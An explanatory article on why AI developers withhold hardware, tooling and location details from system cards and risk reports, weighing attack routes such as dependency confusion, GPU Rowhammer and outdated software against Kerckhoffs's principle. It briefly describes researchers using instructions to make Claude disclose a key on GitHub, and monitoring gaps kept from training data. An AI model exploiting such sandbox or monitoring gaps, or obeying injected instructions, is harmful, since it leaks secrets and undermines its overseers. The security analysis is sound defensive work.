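# Security reasons for withholding tooling and hardware details in published accounts of AI systems

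## What is left out of published accounts, and the reasons given

Developers of artificial intelligence systems describe their work in technical reports, system cards (which set out a model's abilities and risks at release), risk reports, research papers and accounts of incidents. They often leave out hardware details, meaning the type, number, arrangement and location of their machines. They also leave out much about their tooling, the software they use to train, run, test and monitor a model. Sometimes they give security as the reason, and in other cases they give several reasons together or none.

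The best-known case is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). It describes GPT-4 only briefly, as a Transformer (the standard design for language models) that OpenAI trained to predict the next piece of text and then adjusted using human feedback. In a single sentence, the report cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for giving no further details of the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the training compute (the total amount of calculation used in training), the dataset or the training method.

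The GPT-4 Technical Report withholds the amount of training compute even when presenting results that depend on it. OpenAI wanted to show that it could forecast a large model's performance from small ones, so it fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to much smaller training runs. Here L is the model's final prediction error, C is the training compute, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total, which puts GPT-4 at 1 on the axis. Readers can therefore see that the forecast for GPT-4 was accurate, but not how much compute GPT-4 took.

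OpenAI's own explanation for this, the most famous case of withheld hardware details, was mostly commercial. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune that week that the company mainly did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly (Kahn 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*). He said safety would become a reason later, once models had capabilities that "could be easily very harmful", because someone might use the published details to build a dangerous model. Neither his remarks nor the sentence in the report mentions people breaking into OpenAI's machines.

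Three and a half years later the practice is less consistent. The three-paragraph section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no chip, compute figure or architecture, and no reason for omitting them. Yet on the day of release OpenAI announced that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation, at its Stargate site in Texas, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Huang, whose company supplied the chips, named the product as Grace Blackwell NVLink72 and said another 400,000 GPUs were about to come online. An omission from a system card is thus weak evidence that the developer considers the missing fact dangerous, since the developer may disclose it elsewhere, such as in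 a press briefing.

### Kinds of detail

"Hardware and tooling" covers facts of very different sensitivity, and it helps to separate them.

| Kind of detail | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chip type and number | The model of chip, its firmware, and how many the developer used |
| Network | How the machines connect to one another and to the outside |
| Location | The site, building or cloud region |
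| Software and versions | Frameworks, compilers and serving engines, with the release of each |
| Internal package names | The names of code libraries that a developer writes for its own use |
| Test environments | The sandboxes and simulated systems in which a developer examines a model |
| Security controls | Access rules, encryption and monitoring, and the gaps in them |

Google has been fairly open about which chips and software it uses. In its report on the first Gemini models, it named the chips, two generations of its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and said it kept some blocks of machines as spares. For the largest model it gave no chip count, only "a large fleet", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Training Gemini, TPUs, multiple data centers, and risks of cosmic rays*. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* lists TPUs as the hardware and JAX and ML Pathways as the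 software, without version numbers. Gupta and Krishnan (2025), two Google engineers, describe the company's AI software in more detail, from the compiler upwards. Google has a commercial interest in disclosure here, because customers who rent its chips need to know how to program them.

Companies may disclose some data centre locations and withhold others in the same announcement. In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced new Stargate data centres in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and an undisclosed location in the Midwest (Fortune, *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers*, 2025). They may have withheld the Midwest location for security reasons or because a land deal was unfinished.

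Internal package names can help an attacker with reconnaissance, the stage of an attack spent gathering information about the target, even though they look like the most trivial entry in the table. Test environments and security controls look the least trivial, since describing either in full means describing the defences. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers some of this material in detail and some only in general terms. It names a public test environment, the UK AI Security Institute's Control Arena, and reports that Anthropic's monitoring model caught all 37 of one set of simulated attacks there. It describes Anthropic's own sandboxes in general terms, saying that some but not all of the company's autonomous coding agents run inside them. It also lists ten controls that protect Anthropic's models from theft, some of them quite specific. For instance, staff with privileged cloud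 access must log in again every hour, and the network limits how fast data can leave sensitive areas. OpenAI named its controls for Astra by type in the opening overview of the card, listing stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and universal monitoring.

### Ways of withholding

The Astra card's training section is an example of silent omission. It neither describes the hardware nor mentions that the description is missing, so only readers who know what such reports used to contain will notice. Answers to direct questions can also omit details. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents in 2026, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company had not fully answered which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

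Readers can see that something is missing when a redaction is marked. Appendix 7.7 of Anthropic's February risk report consists of the words "Appendix redacted" and a footnote attributing the removal to "public safety considerations". The title has also been removed, so the reader learns almost nothing about the subject. A second footnote with the same explanation is attached to one of the ten security controls, the rule that a second employee must approve access to sensitive resources. That redaction is far more informative because the reader knows what the control is for and roughly how it works, and lacks only some particulars.

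Aggregation replaces an exact value with a range or a vague phrase. Google's "large fleet" is an example, and GPT-4's rescaled axis is similar. The European Union's form for summarising training data uses ranges by design. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The next band down runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, a ten-thousandfold range. The top band has no upper limit, so the answer, though true, is nearly useless for estimating how large the training run was.

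Aggregation can also let a report include an incident that would otherwise be redacted entirely. Anthropic cut one incident completely from its August 2026 risk report. A Claude model that reviewed the report objected that Anthropic could have included an abstracted version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published the objection and called the model's criticisms fair.

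A developer may delay publishing an account of a flaw until it has repaired the flaw, and this security reason ends with the repair. Many delays have more ordinary causes. Anthropic finished the main draft of its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) on 20 August, relying largely on evidence up to that day, and published it in October after reviewers had commented, so the report described the company's defences largely as they stood in August.

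Under tiered access, a developer gives selected people more information than it gives the public. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. Anthropic later showed every redacted passage in the pilot report to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For the February 2026 report, METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had seen five passages that were left out of the public text, and it tried to flag each conclusion that rested on non-public evidence. Such access changes how other readers can interpret a redaction, because someone outside the company has read the hidden text and can object publicly.

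### Five reasons that get mixed

A developer may withhold a detail to protect itself against intrusion, prevent misuse, guard a trade secret, meet a legal or contractual duty, or keep its tests valid. These reasons require different evidence, so a sentence that doesn't separate them is hard to check.

Some details are withheld to protect the developer's systems from intruders. The clearest example above is the redacted particulars of Anthropic's two-person approval rule. The rule appears in a list of measures against theft, and an intruder who knew exactly when it applies could look for a way around it. In a study of how to protect AI models from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) accepted that companies hold security information they cannot "effectively or responsibly communicate externally". In the same passage, its researchers warned of a drawback, which is that one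 security team's private view of the risks may have consequences for people far outside the company.

Misuse is a separate worry, about what a reader could do with the published text or the model itself. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacted passages that would either "directly increase misuse-related risk" or reveal commercially sensitive or proprietary information without enough public benefit to justify it. The second ground is trade secrecy, the same motive Sutskever described, and Anthropic deserves some credit for stating it openly. However, it did not label each cut with its ground in that general notice, and a phrase like "public safety considerations" could cover both intrusion and misuse. The two are connected, because someone who steals a model can then run it without the developer's safeguards. But a recipe for a weapon and the layout of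 an access system are dangerous to publish for different reasons, and a reviewer would need different expertise to judge each.

Legal and contractual duties are harder to document. On the EU form, developers are to list private datasets obtained from third parties only if they are "publicly known". OpenAI entered "N/A" and described the data as coming from partnerships across a diverse set of domains. It cited no confidentiality agreement, so a contractual reason is only an inference, though the form's wording allows for one. A chip supplier or data centre owner could also ask a developer to keep hardware details confidential.

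The last reason, keeping tests valid, applies especially to AI, because a language model may have seen a published test in its training data, and testers would then learn little from the results. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal security blog, describes how Anthropic confined certain weaknesses in its monitoring to the unredacted report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where future models could learn about them. The blogger thought this was reasonable but still counted it as a notable gap in transparency.

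Several of these reasons can apply to the same detail, such as the size of a training cluster. Total training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the length of the run. A competitor who learns the number of chips has one of the four factors and can often guess the others, which makes the number a trade secret. A supplier's contract might also cover it. A government worried about hostile states might see it as a misuse concern, because it hints at what a comparable model requires. An intruder who also knows the cluster's location can judge whether the site is worth attacking. The number has almost no bearing on the validity of tests. OpenAI withheld it for GPT-4 but announced a rounded figure for Astra, so either the reasons that applied in 2023 had weakened by 2026 or the company saw more to gain from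 publicity.

### The vocabulary of intrusion

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a system do something its owner does not want. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, involved both. According to RAND, it began with a vulnerability in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier, but the computer was still running the old version, and an exploit still worked on it.

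That home computer was part of the company's attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could try to enter or influence a system. A threat model describes the attackers a system should withstand, including their abilities and aims. Without one, "secure" has no definite meaning, since a lock that stops a passer-by may not slow down a locksmith.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

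| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks sprayed across the internet | Multifactor login, a log of who accessed what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights only on servers, rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An inventory of software, two independent layers of security |
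| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on data output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024 and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

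A developer's own threat model can be placed on this scale. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic aimed its stronger protections at most non-state attackers and at unsophisticated insiders. It excluded states with novel attack methods and insiders with persistent access to systems that handle the weights. On RAND's definitions, that falls somewhat short of SL3, which covers insider threats as well as criminal groups. At SL4, where the opponents are intelligence agencies, RAND's benchmarks add a secrecy measure, the designation of "sensitive details of the weight security system". RAND does not extend this measure to the number of chips in a cluster or the name of a training framework.

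## How attackers use published details of tooling and hardware

A developer that withholds a detail for security reasons is relying on an argument with three premises, even if its published account never spells them out:

1. The detail would lower an attacker's costs or raise the chance that an attack succeeds.
2. The attacker has no equally cheap way to learn it.
3. The harm avoided is greater than the loss to readers.

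Withholding a detail is justified only if it would help an intruder, the intruder could not easily find it another way, and outside reviewers do not need it to check the results. For example, a version number that would help an intruder may still be worth publishing if a scan of the developer's servers would reveal it anyway.

Taken literally, the first premise is almost always true, because nearly any fact saves an attacker some work. The size of the saving matters more. A break-in usually takes several steps, and its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of working once the earlier steps have worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of working out which software a laboratory runs, a 10% chance of reaching it from outside and a 20% chance of making an exploit work. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. A paper that names the software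 raises the first figure to 100% and the total to 2%, which doubles the risk but still leaves a 98% chance that the attack fails. A paper that revealed an unguarded way in would instead raise the second figure to 100% and the total to 10%.

A well-defended system can still be somewhat easier to attack once its details are public. Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except the key, concerns what defenders should rely on, so it does not settle whether to withhold those details.

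### Evidence from a catalogue of attacks

The most direct advice in favour of withholding comes from *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. According to *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), MITRE's guide to securing AI, the catalogue draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by security researchers and red teams, who play the attacker to test a system. *ATLAS* sorts attacks into tactics, such as reconnaissance or theft of data, and lists the techniques attackers use under each tactic. It also contains mitigations, which are countermeasures matched to techniques, and case studies (68 in the July 2026 release, numbered 2026.07).

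In mitigation AML.M0000, MITRE advises organisations to "limit the public release of technical information about the AI stack" behind their products or services, because adversaries can use it to choose targets and tailor attacks. MITRE also suggests considering limits on organisational information, such as physical locations, researchers' names and department structures, because an outsider might infer technical details from it. The entry covers only the attacker's side and offers no way to weigh what customers, reviewers or other researchers lose, so it supports the argument's first premise but does not address the third.

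MITRE links this advice to 15 techniques and sub-techniques. Most concern the model, its data or the tools that an AI agent can use, and none is an attack on hardware. For agents, MITRE specifically advises against publishing sensitive tool definitions, the events that trigger an agent, and the chains of calls that end in code execution.

The technique closest to reading a technical report is AML.T0000, "Search Open Technical Databases". An adversary searches public research and documentation to learn how and where an organisation uses AI. The sub-techniques cover journals and conference proceedings, preprint repositories, and technical blogs. MITRE notes that blogs often contain more practical material than papers, including the frameworks a company uses. In a companion technique, AML.T0001, an adversary who has already picked a target searches for published attacks on the target's class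 of model.

The case studies show how far attackers have actually used such material. MITRE breaks each one into steps, and nine of the 68 begin with AML.T0000. Five of those nine entries say what kind of publication the attackers used:

- Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley read papers to identify the datasets and model designs behind commercial translation services. They queried the services, trained a copy on the answers, and used the copy to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran change words or drop sentences.
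- A team at Skylight Cyber, a security company, read public talks and patents by Cylance, whose AI product detects malware. The team ended up with a string of text that made the product pass malicious files as safe.
- A team at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, used a published paper to build a stand-in for its own employer's detector of malicious web traffic, and then evaded the real one.
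- Researchers at the same company searched the literature on spotting the web addresses that networks of hijacked computers generate, and defeated a publicly available detector.
- Researchers at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from its documentation before OpenAI had released the full version.

Of the other four, three are red-team exercises whose entries record only that the team gathered information about the target model. In the fourth, a researcher used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find exposed control panels for an AI agent called ClawdBot. This was reconnaissance, but there was no published account to draw on.

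The five documented cases give fairly thin support for withholding hardware and tooling details. The attackers learned about datasets, model designs and detection methods, and no entry mentions a chip, a cluster, a software version or an internal package. The GPT-2 case was also a replication, not a break-in at OpenAI, and the worry was that the copy would be misused. Even where publications helped, they were seldom enough. Skylight made its decisive discovery, that Cylance's product contained a second model whose verdict overrode the first, by running the product with detailed logging switched on.

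All nine attackers were researchers or red teams. MITRE likewise rates AML.T0000 as "demonstrated", meaning it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system. The next level up, "realized", requires use in a real attack. The sub-techniques for journals and technical blogs have the lowest rating, "feasible".

The rating could easily be too low. Reading a paper leaves no trace on the victim's systems, so an investigator who reconstructs a break-in from logs will miss whatever the intruder did before first connecting. But researchers who write up their own attacks include their reading as the first step. The catalogue is therefore better evidence that publications can help an attacker than that real attackers rarely use them.

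### A software version and a known flaw

A version number helps an attacker because public databases list software flaws by version. Suppose an appendix gives the name and release of a serving engine, the program that runs a finished model and answers users' requests. An attacker can look up that release and check whether a working exploit exists. The attack works only if the attacker can reach a machine running the engine and the developer has not yet installed the fix. To guard against such attacks, MITRE advises organisations to limit details that let adversaries connect public vulnerability research to a system in use.

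Two cases in the catalogue show how the later steps can go. In one, attackers exploited a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, to enter their victims' systems. They found unprotected credentials for cloud accounts, tested which language models the accounts could run, and set up a service for selling access. The victims could lose thousands of dollars a day. MITRE lists no reconnaissance before the exploit, and the attackers got in through ordinary web software, which a report on an AI model would rarely mention. Such a report would be just as unlikely to mention the outdated program in the LastPass breach.

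Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many machines. The part of Ray that accepts jobs has no login, so anyone who can reach it can run code on the cluster. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, regards this as a design decision and says that Ray belongs inside a protected network. Oligo, a security company, found that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months. It estimated that the affected machines were worth almost $1 billion. The clusters contained production work from several organisations, along with passwords and access keys.

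An attacker who learns that a laboratory uses Ray knows what to try without knowing the version, since no later release was meant to close this opening. But a paper disclosing this would have added little to that campaign, because attackers could scan the internet for exposed control panels. A cluster behind a proper firewall would not have appeared in the scan, whatever its owner had published.

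The name of a piece of internal software is more useful to an attacker who is already inside the network. The attacker then needs to find out what is running, and every probe risks detection. A published description of the software can replace some of those probes. This benefit is hard to measure, but it applies even to systems that no outsider can reach directly.

For this route to work, a paper would have to reveal the exact release of the software, and the developer would have to still be running it, unpatched, somewhere the attacker can reach. Technical reports often appear months after training began, and by then the software may have changed. Google's model card for Gemini Robotics names a framework without its version, which leaves out the detail an attacker would look up. Similarly, knowing the version of a device's firmware, the low-level software built into it, is useful to an attacker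 only until the device is updated.

### An internal package name

Even a seemingly harmless detail such as a package name has let an outsider run code inside some of the world's largest technology companies. Programmers build software from packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that an installer downloads by name. Public packages come from registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Companies also write packages for their own use and keep them on private servers.

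Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) recounts how the security researcher Alex Birsan noticed a weakness in this arrangement while reading a file from a public PayPal project. The file listed several packages that did not exist on the public npm registry, so Birsan concluded that PayPal kept them privately. That raised the question of which copy an installer would choose if someone published a package of the same name on the public registry.

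When a package name existed in both a public and a private registry, the installer often chose the public copy. In *10th February 2021*, Willison (2021) explains that one common setting of Python's installer made it check both registries and take whichever copy had the higher version number. An outsider could therefore register a company's internal package name publicly and wait for the company's machines to fetch the outsider's code. Birsan called this dependency confusion.

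Birsan tried the technique on real companies, and his code reached more than 35 of them, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Netflix and Tesla, according to CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack*. At Apple it ran on several machines inside the internal network, as AppleInsider reported in *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack*. The companies paid more than $130,000 in rewards for the discovery. Hasnain (2021), in *Dependency Confusion*, quotes Birsan as calling the technique "nearly sure-fire", even against very large technology companies. The causes of the breaches ranged from single mistakes on programmers' own computers to build systems that were vulnerable throughout.

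This is much stronger evidence for the first premise than the case studies that begin with research papers. Birsan mainly needed the name of an internal package. He didn't need a password or a flaw in the companies' own code, and one person could repeat the attack across dozens of targets.

An unknown attacker later used the method in a real attack on AI developers. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, PyPI hosted a malicious package named `torchtriton`, the same name as a component of PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building AI models. People who installed the experimental nightly version of PyTorch on Linux during that time could receive the attacker's package instead of the real one. According to MITRE, the package collected system details, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them out. PyTorch removed the dependency and renamed it in response.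 Secrecy could hardly have protected PyTorch, because an open-source project has to tell its users which components to install.

The underlying fault was in how organisations set up their installers. *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in a catalogue kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source software body, describes the root cause as closest to negligence. It adds that organisations had to fix the problem one repository or one build at a time. Most installers could be set to use only the private registry, though the foundation was not sure that all of them could. A leaked internal name does little harm to a company that has changed this setting everywhere, but it may do a lot if the company has missed one build server, and a large company may not know whether it has. That uncertainty is a fair reason to remove such names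 from a report, especially as the sentence usually reads just as well without them.

Model names can create a similar risk, even if they were safe when they were published. Researchers at Unit 42, a security team, searched for references to models whose original owners had deleted their accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They found such references in cloud companies' catalogues, source code, documentation and example notebooks. They then registered an abandoned account name, uploaded their own model under the original model's name, and showed that Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms would deploy it.

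A paper can expose a developer to dependency confusion only if it prints the exact name of an internal package. A phrase such as "our internal evaluation library" is not enough. The name is most likely to slip out in a list of dependencies in released code, an error message in an incident report, or the transcript of an AI agent's work, since the agent may load internal packages by name.

### A chip and its memory

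Some attacks work only on certain chips. Rowhammer is the best-known example. A memory chip stores bits as small electric charges in rows of cells, and reading one row many times in quick succession can disturb neighboring rows enough to flip a bit. A program can use this effect to alter data it has no permission to change. The attack's success depends on how the manufacturer built the memory and whether the machine uses error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the machine can detect and repair such changes.

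For about a decade, work on Rowhammer dealt mainly with the memory of ordinary processors. In 2025 Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed in *GPUHammer* that Rowhammer could also work on a GPU. They flipped eight bits in the GDDR6 memory of an Nvidia A6000. A single well-placed flip in a stored image-recognition model cut its accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. They produced no flips on the A100, an Nvidia data centre chip with a different kind of memory. Nvidia advised customers to switch on ECC, which can slow some AI work on the A6000 by up to 10%.

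An attacker who reads that a model runs on A6000s therefore learns that this method may be worth trying, while a mention of the A100 suggests that this version of it probably is not. Knowing the chip saves the attacker a good deal of wasted effort, but the hardest part is still running a program on the same GPU as the victim's model. That is plausible where a cloud company lets several customers share a chip, but on a cluster that a developer reserves for its own training runs, the attacker would have to break in first. The Toronto team also demonstrated sabotage, which is a different task from stealing a model's weights.

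A paper would therefore have to give the exact chip and memory type, and ideally also whether ECC was on and who else could use the machine. Most hardware descriptions name only the chip, but readers can often find the memory type from that, since manufacturers publish it for each product. When Jensen Huang posted the name of the Grace Blackwell system on which OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra, anyone could look up its memory in Nvidia's specifications, but the post did not reveal how OpenAI had configured the machines. The number of chips, which developers guard at least as closely, does not affect whether the attack works on any one of them.

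### A location

An address is useful to an attacker who wants to damage a building, cut its power or data lines, or get a person or equipment inside. MITRE includes physical locations in AML.M0000, but only because outsiders might infer technical details from them. The case for withholding an address to prevent sabotage therefore needs separate support.

One reason to withhold a data centre's location is that it can't be changed quickly. A developer can replace a vulnerable version of a program in an afternoon and rename a package in a week, but a data centre may stay on the same site for decades. Its published location keeps whatever value it has to an attacker for all that time.

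The value of location details to a saboteur depends on how precise they are. A site the size of the one in Texas where OpenAI trained Astra needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide from anyone seriously looking. A saboteur would gain more from knowing which hall holds the training cluster, which substation feeds it, and whether another site could take over its work. Reports on AI models seldom have a reason to include these details. The risk lies in passages on network layout and reliability. A saboteur who read there that a whole training run depended on one building would learn that one successful attack could stop it.

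Relatively few groups could act on a site's published location. Attacking a guarded site takes people, equipment and a willingness to accept the consequences, and the states best able to do it also have satellites and spies to find it. A location is therefore less useful to most attackers than a package name, though a successful attack could do far more harm. Naming a cloud region helps an attacker even less, because a region may cover many buildings across a metropolitan area.

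### Which details help most

Descriptions of security controls rank above all four of these routes. A 2026 case in MITRE's catalogue shows why. Microsoft security researchers studied the code of a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude respond to requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. They worked out that some of Claude's commands ran inside a sandbox, with secret keys removed, and that another ran outside it. They used that knowledge to write instructions that led Claude to disclose a key. The researchers reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May.

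Attackers can use the exact location of a gap in a developer's controls. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that some but not all of its autonomous coding agents run inside sandboxes. An attacker who reads this learns that gaps exist but not where they are. Developers can reasonably use this distinction to decide what to publish about their controls. AI systems may also read public reports about how they are overseen, so developers need to consider them as well as human intruders.

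The table ranks the details from most to least useful to attackers, based on how much each one helps on its own and how many attackers could act on it.

| Detail | What a paper would have to reveal | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in security controls | Which actions escape monitoring, or which tools run outside a sandbox | A way to reach the system |
| Internal package names | The exact name | An installer that also accepts public packages |
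| Software and firmware versions | The exact release, still in use | An unrepaired flaw and a route to the machine |
| Chip and memory type | The model, and whether error correction is on | A program running on the same chip |
| Exact location | The building, or the lines that supply it | People or weapons at the site |
| Chip count, general framework names, cloud region | A number or a broad label | Almost everything else |

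The order is a judgement that depends on the threat model. A developer worried mainly about a hostile state might put location near the top. A developer that rents shared GPUs should care more about revealing which chip it uses than one with its own cluster. A package name drops to the bottom once every installer in the company ignores public copies, as does a version number once the developer has installed the fix.

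The last row matters most for the reports described earlier because it includes several of the details that developers most often withhold, such as the size of a training cluster. An attacker could use the cluster's size to decide whether a target is worth attacking, but the leading developers are already obvious targets, and knowing the size does not help an attacker break in. A developer that withholds a chip count for security reasons needs to identify some further fact that makes the number dangerous.

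Attackers can combine details from separate publications. A framework's name in a paper, a release number in a job advertisement and the address of a control panel in a conference slide might each pass a review, but together give an attacker a plan. A reviewer who checks one document at a time will miss this. The possibility justifies some caution about minor details, but a developer could use the same reasoning to withhold anything. The argument is therefore convincing only when the developer can identify, at least to a reviewer with access to the withheld text, which other details an attacker would combine with it.

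## Kerckhoffs's principle and security through obscurity

Security specialists commonly reject "security through obscurity", which means relying mainly on attackers' ignorance of how a system works to protect it. That rejection grew out of a nineteenth-century rule about military ciphers, and the rule is much narrower than the slogan. Critics of secretive AI reports sometimes overlook this and treat the rejection as settling the matter.

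### A rule written for armies

A cipher consists of a system, which is the general method of scrambling a message, and a key, which is the particular setting that the sender and receiver share. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could capture it without doing any harm. The third was that users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked.

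Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the physical parts of a system, such as tables, codebooks and machines. An army has to give this material to many officers, and the enemy might capture some of it in any battle. He stressed that this could happen even if every officer and clerk was loyal.

Kerckhoffs limited the rule to ciphers that commanders would use among themselves indefinitely. He thought many ingenious schemes would be good enough for a brief exchange of letters between a few people. A private AI cluster falls between these two cases, because far fewer people know its layout than would carry an army's codebook, but the layout may stay in use for years.

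Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries held that wartime orders stop mattering within three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break was good enough. Kerckhoffs answered that a besieged commander's message to a relief army stays valuable for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every later one in the same key. Similarly, a developer may need to withhold a software version from an AI report only until it installs a fix, but it needs to withhold a building's layout for far longer.

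Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, turned Kerckhoffs's principle into a mathematical assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this pessimistic and therefore safe, and also realistic in the long run, since users must expect the enemy to discover their system. To the objection that codebreakers often don't know which system they face, he replied that the unknown choice of system can count as part of the key.

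Shannon's reply gives a way to measure how much security hiding the choice of system adds. For an attacker, having to guess among ten equally likely systems is equivalent to facing a key that is log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits longer. A modern encryption key often has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Adding four more bits multiplies the number of guesses by sixteen with almost no extra work, compared with the tenfold increase from hiding the system.

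A key is also easier to keep secret and to replace than a design. Often only one person or machine holds the key, and the owner can issue a new one in minutes. Engineers, contractors, suppliers and former employees may all know a design, and changing it can mean rewriting software or buying new machines. A leaked design exposes everyone who uses it, rather than the single user usually exposed by a stolen key. The owner of a random key can also calculate how long an attacker would need to guess it, which nobody can do for a design.

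*(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the introduction to an English translation, points out that people often forget the requirement that users be able to replace the key. A password that nobody changes loses much of its advantage over a fixed design. An AI developer might therefore ask what it could change after a leak, and how quickly. It may be able to change less than it hopes. Kerckhoffs warned that armies could not count on changing their keys at will during a long campaign.

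### Relying on obscurity or adding it

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should remain secure even when outsiders know how it works. A developer can build a system that meets this standard and still withhold the plans. Attackers then have to work out the design themselves, which takes time and can lead to mistakes.

A developer can check whether it relies on obscurity or only uses it as an extra layer by imagining that a withheld passage has been made public. It relies on obscurity if it would have to shut down the cluster, and uses it as an extra layer if it would just change a few names and watch its logs more closely. The secrecy measure at RAND's fourth security level is an extra layer because it comes on top of strong technical defences.

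Secrecy can weaken a system over time, even when it is only an extra layer of protection. People who believe nobody knows about a flaw have less reason to fix it, and outsiders who cannot see a design cannot report its faults. The secret may also leak without the owner noticing, so the owner keeps relying on protection that no longer exists.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, recounted in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that his team once gave a company nine months to deal with a flaw before publishing it. The company spent all nine months arguing over which department was to blame.

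A more serious case involved the processors that banks used to protect the PINs for cash machines. These had been in use for about 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had taken notice of them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more. In a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson judged that these attacks had made the technology largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed both the attacks and the discovery that the processors needed replacing.

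How much a developer loses through secrecy depends on what it hides. Outsiders could find faults in a design or a piece of code by studying it, but the number of chips in a cluster has no faults to find, so hiding that number does not deprive the developer of any repairs.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to reconcile two slogans. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 article, which asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases:

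| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

The position of a minefield belongs in the military box. Facts that anyone can look up are in the public domain, so repeating them changes little. A warning about a newly discovered flaw may help both attackers and defenders, which is a reason to send it first to people who can fix the flaw. Swire ranks each effect only as high or low, so the model does not settle close cases. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post that praised the article, called it "semi-mathematical" for this reason.

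Swire thought that secrecy usually works less well for computers than for military bases because attackers can try again and again. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he compared a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but later ones will walk around it. A secret defence's value depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and whether they can tell one another.

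Swire also imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them with traps that would freeze the program for good. Trying one would be a serious risk for someone with a single copy, but someone with many copies could sacrifice a few, find the safe way in and post it online.

Dave Aitel, who worked in computer security, objected that an attacker needs only one copy of a program because it can be run any number of times. Swire replied that an attacker cannot always do this, for example when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes the exchange. Swire's exception fits a private AI cluster quite well. An outsider can install a popular serving engine at home and attack it as often as they like, but would have to get into a developer's network to do the same to the developer's own installation.

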